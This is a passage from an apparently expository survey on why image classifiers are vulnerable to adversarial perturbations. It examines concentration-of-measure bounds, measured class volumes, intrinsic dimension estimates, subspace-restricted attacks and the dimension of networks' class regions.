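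Pal and colleagues also give an example in which the theorem for the sphere gives no useful bound. One class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point, and its density grows without limit towards that point. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat boundary that cuts off the small cap around the point separates the two classes. In any dimension, a perturbation of 0.01 can push only about 10% of the class in the cap out of it. The theorem still holds because its bound also depends on the highest density of the class, which is infinite here.

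### Measuring the volume of image classes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how small real classes are. For each class, they used principal component analysis to find the directions in which its images vary, then fitted a box around the images with its sides along those directions. They summarised its volume as

λ = −ln(volume) / d

A box that fills the whole cube has λ = 0. Otherwise e^(−λ) is the typical side length, in the sense of the geometric mean. The averages over all classes were:

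| Image size | d | VegSeed | Food-30 | ResynthDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 3,072 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.28 |
| 48×48 | 6,912 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 1.66 |
| 64×64 | 12,288 | 1.82 | 1.53 | 2.02 |
| 96×96 | 27,648 | 2.91 | 2.27 | 2.70 |

For the seed photographs in VegSeed, the typical side shrinks from 0.45 at 32×32 to 0.05 at 96×96. The volume would shrink exponentially with d even if λ stayed constant, and it shrinks faster because λ rises.

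Much of this comes from properties that all the images share, such as the similarity between neighbouring pixels. A box around images from all VegSeed classes has λ = 2.31 at 96×96. Boxes around single classes still have a much smaller volume, and the difference in λ grows from 0.37 at 32×32 to 0.60 at 96×96.

With these values, the cube bound no longer guarantees that any images are vulnerable. If a class lies entirely in its box, its highest density U is at least 1/volume, or e^(λd). For Food-30 at 64×64, with λ = 1.53 and an MSE of 10⁻⁴, the exponent changes from −3.9 to about +18,797, and the guaranteed share of vulnerable images falls from 99.7% to a negative number with more than 8,000 digits. For the bound to be useful again, the MSE would have to be about λ/π, or 0.49. That is an RMS change of 0.70 per value, which is more than it takes to turn any picture uniformly grey.

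Shafahi and colleagues recognized that real classes might have no volume, and suggested adding a little random noise to every pixel before applying the theorem. This makes the density finite but does not help much. With noise of up to ±8/255, a class that varies in only a few directions still has a density that grows almost as fast as 16^d, which corresponds to a λ of nearly 2.8.

### How reliable are the boxes?

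The boxes are a crude measure, because a box in d dimensions has zero volume unless it contains more than d images. VegSeed has only 300 photographs per class and Food-30 has 500, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues flipped, rotated, cropped, filtered and compressed the photographs to produce at least 30,000 images per class. They describe this as a numerical device, not as an attempt to sample the real class. A hundred altered versions of one photograph vary much less than a hundred new photographs, so some sides of the box are probably too short.

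Even with independent images, 30,000 are barely enough at 96×96. If the images were Gaussian, the small sample would make λ too large by about 0.4 at that size, compared with 0.03 at 32×32. This could explain part of the rise from 0.80 to 2.91 on VegSeed, but not all of it. Altered copies are not independent, so the effect may be larger. Using a box also biases λ in the opposite direction, because the box includes many corners that contain no images. Checking how many new photographs fall inside each box would give a better idea of how these errors balance.

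The main conclusion does not depend on precise values. For 64×64 images and an MSE of 10⁻⁴, the cube bound is vacuous once U exceeds about 330. This happens when a class fills less than 0.3% of the cube, which corresponds to λ = 0.0005. The measured λ for Food-30 is more than 3,000 times as large. The necessary condition of Pal and colleagues is also easy to meet, since an RMS change of 0.01 requires a λ of only about 0.04 for a class region inside the pixel cube.

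### Why a small volume does not guarantee robustness

Small classes can still be too close together for robust classification. For example, two classes could lie on parallel flat sheets 0.001 apart. Neither sheet has any volume, so λ is infinite for both. But every point halfway between them is 0.0005 from each sheet, and any answer the classifier gives there is wrong for one of the classes. If the two classes lie on the same sheet and overlap completely, even ordinary accuracy is impossible.

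Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition. Each class must have a set that contains nearly all its images, and few of its images may lie within 2ε of another class's set. A robust classifier then exists, because it can give the same answer everywhere within ε of a class's set. The proof does not show how to learn such a classifier from a limited number of examples. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the separation condition generally intractable to check on real images, so their measurements show only that robustness is not ruled out by a lack of localisation.

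The measurements also don't show why the researchers' networks became easier to fool at higher resolutions, even though the classes occupied a smaller and smaller part of the cube. The researchers leave open whether the cause lies in the geometry, the data or the networks.

Other researchers have directly estimated how far a classifier's errors could be from most images. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) did this for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that, in most settings, the best networks were far less robust than concentration alone would allow. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) found that concentration limits robustness even less. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it estimated that concentration would allow an error under attack as low as 6.3%, while the earlier method gave 18.1%. The best published defence has an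 error of about 25% at that budget, and ordinary networks do far worse.

These estimates may be too optimistic, because they allow the errors to lie wherever they do least harm, whether or not such a classifier could be learned. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that a realistic limit must account for the images' labels. Still, both the estimates and the measured volumes indicate that concentration of measure explains little of the vulnerability of current image classifiers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise describes the sphere bound as a warning about geometry that is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

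### Existence and the one-step attack

Even where these theorems apply, they show only that an adversarial example exists. The proofs compare volumes and do not use gradients. The cube theorem would hold even for a classifier whose loss is flat around every image, where FGSM would have no direction to follow. Gilmer and colleagues needed an iterative attack to find the errors on their spheres, and they note that finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

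*Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) partly closes this gap with attacks that run in polynomial time, which means their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. But the result applies to inputs whose values are independent, and it does not show that a single gradient step is enough.

The choice of norm matters too, because the cube theorem is strong for ℓ2 perturbations but weak for the ℓ∞ budgets of FGSM. For example, on a 64×64 colour image, an ℓ2 perturbation of just over 0.5 can always fool the classifier that looks only at the top left pixel, by changing that one pixel. Spreading the same ℓ2 norm evenly over all 12,288 values gives an ℓ∞ budget of only 0.0045 per value. If images were evenly spread over the cube, FGSM with this budget would fool the classifier on 0.9% of them, and no other attack within the budget could do better.

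## Ambient dimension, intrinsic dimension and the directions left open to an attack

Real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so they fill almost none of the space of possible pixel values. Training images therefore vary in only a few of the directions in which an attacker can change an image. Several researchers attribute adversarial examples to the remaining directions. Some experiments support this explanation, but most cannot separate the effect of these directions from the effect of having more pixels.

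### Four kinds of dimension

A set of 28×28 pictures could show the same soft white spot at different positions on a black background. The ambient dimension, also called the input dimension d, is 784. The intrinsic dimension k is 2, because the spot can only move sideways or up and down. The codimension is d − k, here 782. An attacker who can change only the top half of the picture is limited to a subspace of 392 dimensions.

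Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways to make a small change to a picture and stay within the set. As the spot moves across the picture it lights up different pixels, so the whole set spreads over many directions in pixel space. But from any one picture, the spot can move in only two independent directions, so the set's intrinsic dimension is two. Mathematicians call a smooth set of this kind a manifold, and the manifold hypothesis is that real images lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold.

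### Estimating the intrinsic dimension of images

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated k from the distances between neighbouring images. In a k-dimensional set, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours inside it by 2^k. When k is large, most neighbours are therefore near the edge of any such ball, and the distances to the nearest few are almost equal. If T₁, …, Tₙ are the distances from an image to its n nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimate is

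k ≈ 1 / (average of log(Tₙ/Tⱼ))

where the average runs over the n − 1 closer neighbours. Distances of 5, 8 and 10 give an estimate of 2.2, while 9, 9.5 and 10 give 12.8. Pope and colleagues averaged the logarithms over many images before inverting, with these results:

| Dataset | Input dimension d | 3 neighbours | 5 neighbours | 10 neighbours | 20 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
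| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

From MNIST to ImageNet, d grows 192-fold, but the estimated intrinsic dimension grows less than fourfold. By these estimates, the codimension is more than 98% of d on all three datasets. Comparing the datasets therefore can't show whether vulnerability depends on the codimension or on the number of pixels, since the two are nearly equal.

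To check the method, Pope and colleagues used an image generator that turns 128 random numbers into a picture. When all but ten numbers are fixed, the pictures can vary in at most ten ways, and the estimates for pictures of one dog breed were close to 10. With 64 or 128 free numbers, however, the estimates from 10,000 pictures levelled off at about 32 or below, too low in both cases to distinguish one from the other. The true value for ImageNet may therefore be well above 43.

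Other methods give different answers. Haldar, Xing and Song used three of them in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, and Pope and colleagues compared four:

| Method | Source | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances to 5 neighbours | Pope and colleagues | 11 | 21 |
| Distances to 5 neighbours | Haldar and colleagues | 13 | 28 |
| Distances to 2 neighbours | Pope and colleagues | 15 | 11 |
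| Distances to 2 neighbours | Haldar and colleagues | 15 | 32 |
| Distances to neighbours, adjusted for curvature and uneven density | Pope and colleagues | 25 | 96 |
| Shortest paths through neighbouring images | Pope and colleagues | 7 | 7 |
| Main directions of variation among nearby images | Haldar and colleagues | 38 | 9 |

Even the order of the two datasets depends on the method, and the two teams got very different values for CIFAR-10 although both used the distances to two neighbours. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) used a diffusion model and estimated MNIST's intrinsic dimension at about 97. The same method gave about 30 for digits shrunk to 12×12, so intrinsic dimension can also depend on image size. All of these values are far below the number of pixels, but they give little support to an argument that needs an exact value or a ranking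 of similar datasets.

### Weights that training never changes

A linear classifier shows why unused directions could be dangerous. Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training images to the weight vector w. If all the training images lie in a k-dimensional subspace, every update does too, so the part of w in the other d − k directions keeps its random starting values. Those values don't affect the score of any training image, so they don't affect the training loss either.

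With the usual starting variance of 1/d, the untrained part of w has a length of about √((d − k)/d). Changing the answer by moving only in the unused directions then takes an ℓ2 perturbation of about

|f(x)| · √(d/(d − k))

where f(x) is the score. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied ReLU networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. By Haldar and colleagues' account, their bound has this form up to constants.

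Since k is much smaller than d, the square root is close to 1 and the ℓ2 norm hardly depends on image size, but the change per pixel shrinks as images get larger. Reversing a score of 2 takes a root-mean-square change of about 18/255 with 784 inputs but only 1.3/255 with 150,528. A one-step attack automatically exploits the directions in which training did not change w, because the loss gradient of a linear classifier is a multiple of the whole of w.

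This explanation depends on the starting weights. Smaller starting weights or weight decay would shrink the untrained part. Haldar and colleagues note that, in theory, long enough training makes it negligible because the trained weights keep growing. They therefore consider it a real factor in networks trained for a limited time, but not the main cause of adversarial examples.

### A cue in the unused directions

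Haldar and colleagues propose a cause of adversarial vulnerability that long training does not remove. In their model, images form clusters, and every image in a cluster has the same small random shift across pixel space. The shift reveals which cluster an image belongs to, so a network learns to use it. An attacker can then imitate the shifts of the other class without changing anything that varies within a cluster.

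They proved that such attacks exist for two-layer ReLU networks trained to convergence, while accuracy on unaltered images stays high. As the number of unused directions grows, their upper bound on the attack's ℓ2 norm falls and then levels off, while the bound on its ℓ∞ norm goes to zero. The theorem assumes that the cluster centres are nearly perpendicular to one another and has not been extended to deep networks.

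To test the idea on real images, they added a grey border to MNIST digits and trained a convolutional network for each border width. A border three pixels wide raises d from 784 to 1,156 and adds no information. Networks trained on digits with wider borders were easier to fool in both norms, and the ℓ2 perturbation needed levelled off as the theory predicts. The ℓ∞ result was the same on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes.

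The border was an intervention, so the change in the images caused the loss of robustness. It is less clear that the theorem's mechanism was responsible. A convolutional network applies the same filters to the border as to the digit, so it has no separate first-layer weights for the border pixels. The border also adds pixels and unused directions in equal numbers, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

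The finding that networks for larger photographs of dogs and churches were more vulnerable has the same limitation. Between 64 and 320 pixels per side, the input dimension d grew 25-fold, while the intrinsic dimension estimated from five neighbours rose only from 20.9 to 22.8, so the numbers of pixels and unused directions again grew together.

Extra pixels seem to harm ordinary accuracy much less than robustness. Pope and colleagues trained classifiers to tell two dog breeds apart in generated pictures. Raising the number of free inputs to the generator from 16 to 128 increased the number of training pictures needed for a given accuracy, but enlarging the pictures from 16×16 to 256×256 by copying pixels had little or no effect on that number. So a network can learn a task equally well at two image sizes and still be less robust at one of them.

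### How little of the neighbourhood the training images cover

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) gives a different reason why codimension might matter. A robust classifier must correctly classify every point within ε of the real images. These points form a d-dimensional tube around the manifold, even if the manifold itself has only two dimensions. Adversarial training guarantees correct answers at best in a ball of radius ε around each training image, and in high dimensions those balls can leave nearly all of the tube uncovered.

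Suppose the manifold is a flat sheet of area A with N training images on it. The share of the tube inside the balls is then at most

2πε²N / (A·d)

With A = 1, ε = 0.1 and N = 1,000, the circles of radius 0.1 around the training images have 31 times the area of the sheet, so they can easily cover it. The balls still cover very little of the tube:

| Input dimension d | Share of the tube covered, at most |
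|---|---|
| 784 | 8.0% |
| 3,072 | 2.0% |
| 150,528 | 0.04% |

This happens because nearly every point of a high-dimensional tube is almost ε away from the sheet. Such a point is inside a ball only if a training image lies almost directly below it.

Haldar and colleagues suggest that adversarial training works because the attacked images vary in all d directions, which closes the gap between intrinsic and ambient dimension. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell calculate that varying in every direction is not enough to cover the tube. But their result assumes that the classifier is wrong everywhere outside the balls, where a network may still be right. They prove, for example, that a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image can be robust with far fewer examples, because its boundaries extend naturally into the unused directions.

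Deep networks may place their boundaries much less favourably. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) describes a boundary that first settles close to the manifold and then bends into dimples around images of different classes, so a short step away from the manifold can cross the boundary. This resembles Tanay and Griffin's boundary tilting, except that the boundary is curved.

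### Does a higher intrinsic dimension help or hurt?

If unused directions make a classifier vulnerable, raising k while d stays fixed should make it more robust. Haldar and colleagues found this in a simulation with 2,000 input values. But the distance between cluster centres also grew like √k, while the spread within each cluster stayed about the same, so quadrupling k doubled the distance between clusters. This wider separation could explain the result even if unused directions had no effect.

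Other arguments predict that a higher intrinsic dimension increases vulnerability. Gilmer and colleagues' concentric spheres have an intrinsic dimension of 499 in a 500-dimensional space, leaving only one direction off the sphere at each point, yet the attack found errors close to most points without leaving the sphere. Fawzi and colleagues' theorem about smooth image generators guarantees an adversarial perturbation whose size relative to the image vector's length shrinks as the number of generator inputs grows. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's lower bound on the number of balls needed to cover a tube also grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension k, but only as a power of the codimension.

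Real datasets give some support to this second view. Digits enlarged to 56×56 by copying pixels have a slightly higher codimension than CIFAR-10 images, yet CIFAR-10 classifiers are much easier to fool. Codimension cannot explain this difference, but CIFAR-10's higher intrinsic dimension or lower contrast might.

The pattern is weaker among datasets of 32×32 colour images. Pope and colleagues estimate a lower intrinsic dimension, k, for SVHN house numbers than for CIFAR-10, which fits the lower attack success rates on SVHN. Their estimates for CIFAR-100 are also slightly lower than for CIFAR-10, but CIFAR-100 is easier to attack, probably because it has ten times as many classes. These are correlations among three datasets that were not designed to differ only in k.

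### Attacks confined to a subspace

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, kept the images and networks fixed and restricted the attack. For each image, they picked a new random set of m of the d input values and let PGD change only those. They also tried random subspaces whose directions mix many pixels. They tested a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs at 224×224.

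For each norm, the curves of success against ε had nearly the same shape whatever the value of m. They lined up once the budget was rescaled to

ε · (m/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

and p is the norm that limits the attack. The exponent is 1 for an ℓ∞ budget and 1/2 for an ℓ2 budget. To keep the same success rate, an attacker with fewer values to change needs a budget larger by these factors:

| Share of values the attacker can change | Values on a 224×224 photograph | ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 budget |
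|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 150,528 | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 37,632 | 4 | 2 |
| 10% | 15,053 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 1,505 | 100 | 10 |

The rule can be derived from a linear classifier. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights on the pixels they can change, so limiting the attack to a random tenth of the pixels cuts the shift to about a tenth. Under an ℓ2 budget, the shift is proportional to the square root of the sum of squared weights, so it falls only to about √0.1, or 32%, of its full value. The same calculation applies to the rise in loss that FGSM predicts, but the experiments used PGD.

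Godfrey and colleagues found that the attack's success rate fell markedly only when the attacker could change less than about 10% of the values. That threshold depends on the budgets they tried, because an attack with a generous budget can lose most of its strength with little effect on its success rate. Their success rate also counts images that the network misclassified before the attack, so the ImageNet curve starts at about 27%.

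The experiment changes only how many directions the attacker can use, so it is good evidence that more directions make a given network easier to fool. Godfrey and colleagues also suggest that restricting the attacker to m directions is effectively the same as having m-dimensional data. That does not follow for networks trained on smaller images, because their weights would be different. For example, the network that averages blocks of copied pixels has the same minimum ℓ∞ distortion at every image size.

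We also can't tell from the ℓ2 rule whether attacks succeed by leaving the manifold. A random subspace captures about the same share of a gradient's squared length wherever the gradient points, so the rule would look the same if the network were sensitive only to the k directions in which real images vary.

### The dimension of a network's class regions

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli studied the dimension of the network's own categories rather than that of the images. For each class, they considered all the inputs, realistic or not, that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this region by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the confidence passed 90%.

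They measured dimension in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. The second method uses the distances to the two nearest neighbours. For the network regions it gives only a lower bound, since a reliable estimate would take far more samples than the million they used. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

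| Set of inputs | Participation ratio | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Real images of one class | about 10 | about 20 to 24 |
| Class region, ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Class region, most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 had lower-dimensional regions. The dimension also varied between classes. In one of the most robust networks, the region for deer had a participation ratio of 80, and samples from it were recognisable as deer, while samples from high-dimensional regions looked like noise. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 for an ordinary ResNet-50, compared with about 20 for real images of a class, and it was again lower for more robust networks. For CLIP, the participation ratio was over 135,000 even when the text was a meaningless string of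 letters.

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a high-dimensional region fills so much of pixel space that every image lies close to it. Using a simplified model in which the regions are ellipsoids, they calculated that the average squared distance from a random image to the region falls from about 500 to 50 as the region's dimension rises to 3,072. For real networks, the distance from random noise to the sampled region also shrank as the measured dimension grew.

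The sampling method may produce part of this relationship. If a tiny change is enough to make an ordinary network label noise as a cat, the search stops close to where it started, and the samples are still nearly random noise. Random noise varies about equally in all 3,072 directions, so the measured dimension is high. In a robust network, the search must go further, and the samples resemble each other more. Robustness would then lower the measured dimension, rather than a low dimension making the network robust.

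The word "dimension" is also misleading here. If a network's confidence changes continuously, an input above the 90% threshold stays above it after a small enough change in any direction. The region therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions for every such network, however robust. Networks differ in how evenly the samples spread over those dimensions.

The link with robustness is a correlation among published networks, which also differ in size, training data and training method. None of them was trained specifically to reduce the dimension of its class regions. Reducing that dimension without adversarial training, and then attacking the network, would test whether a lower dimension makes it more robust.
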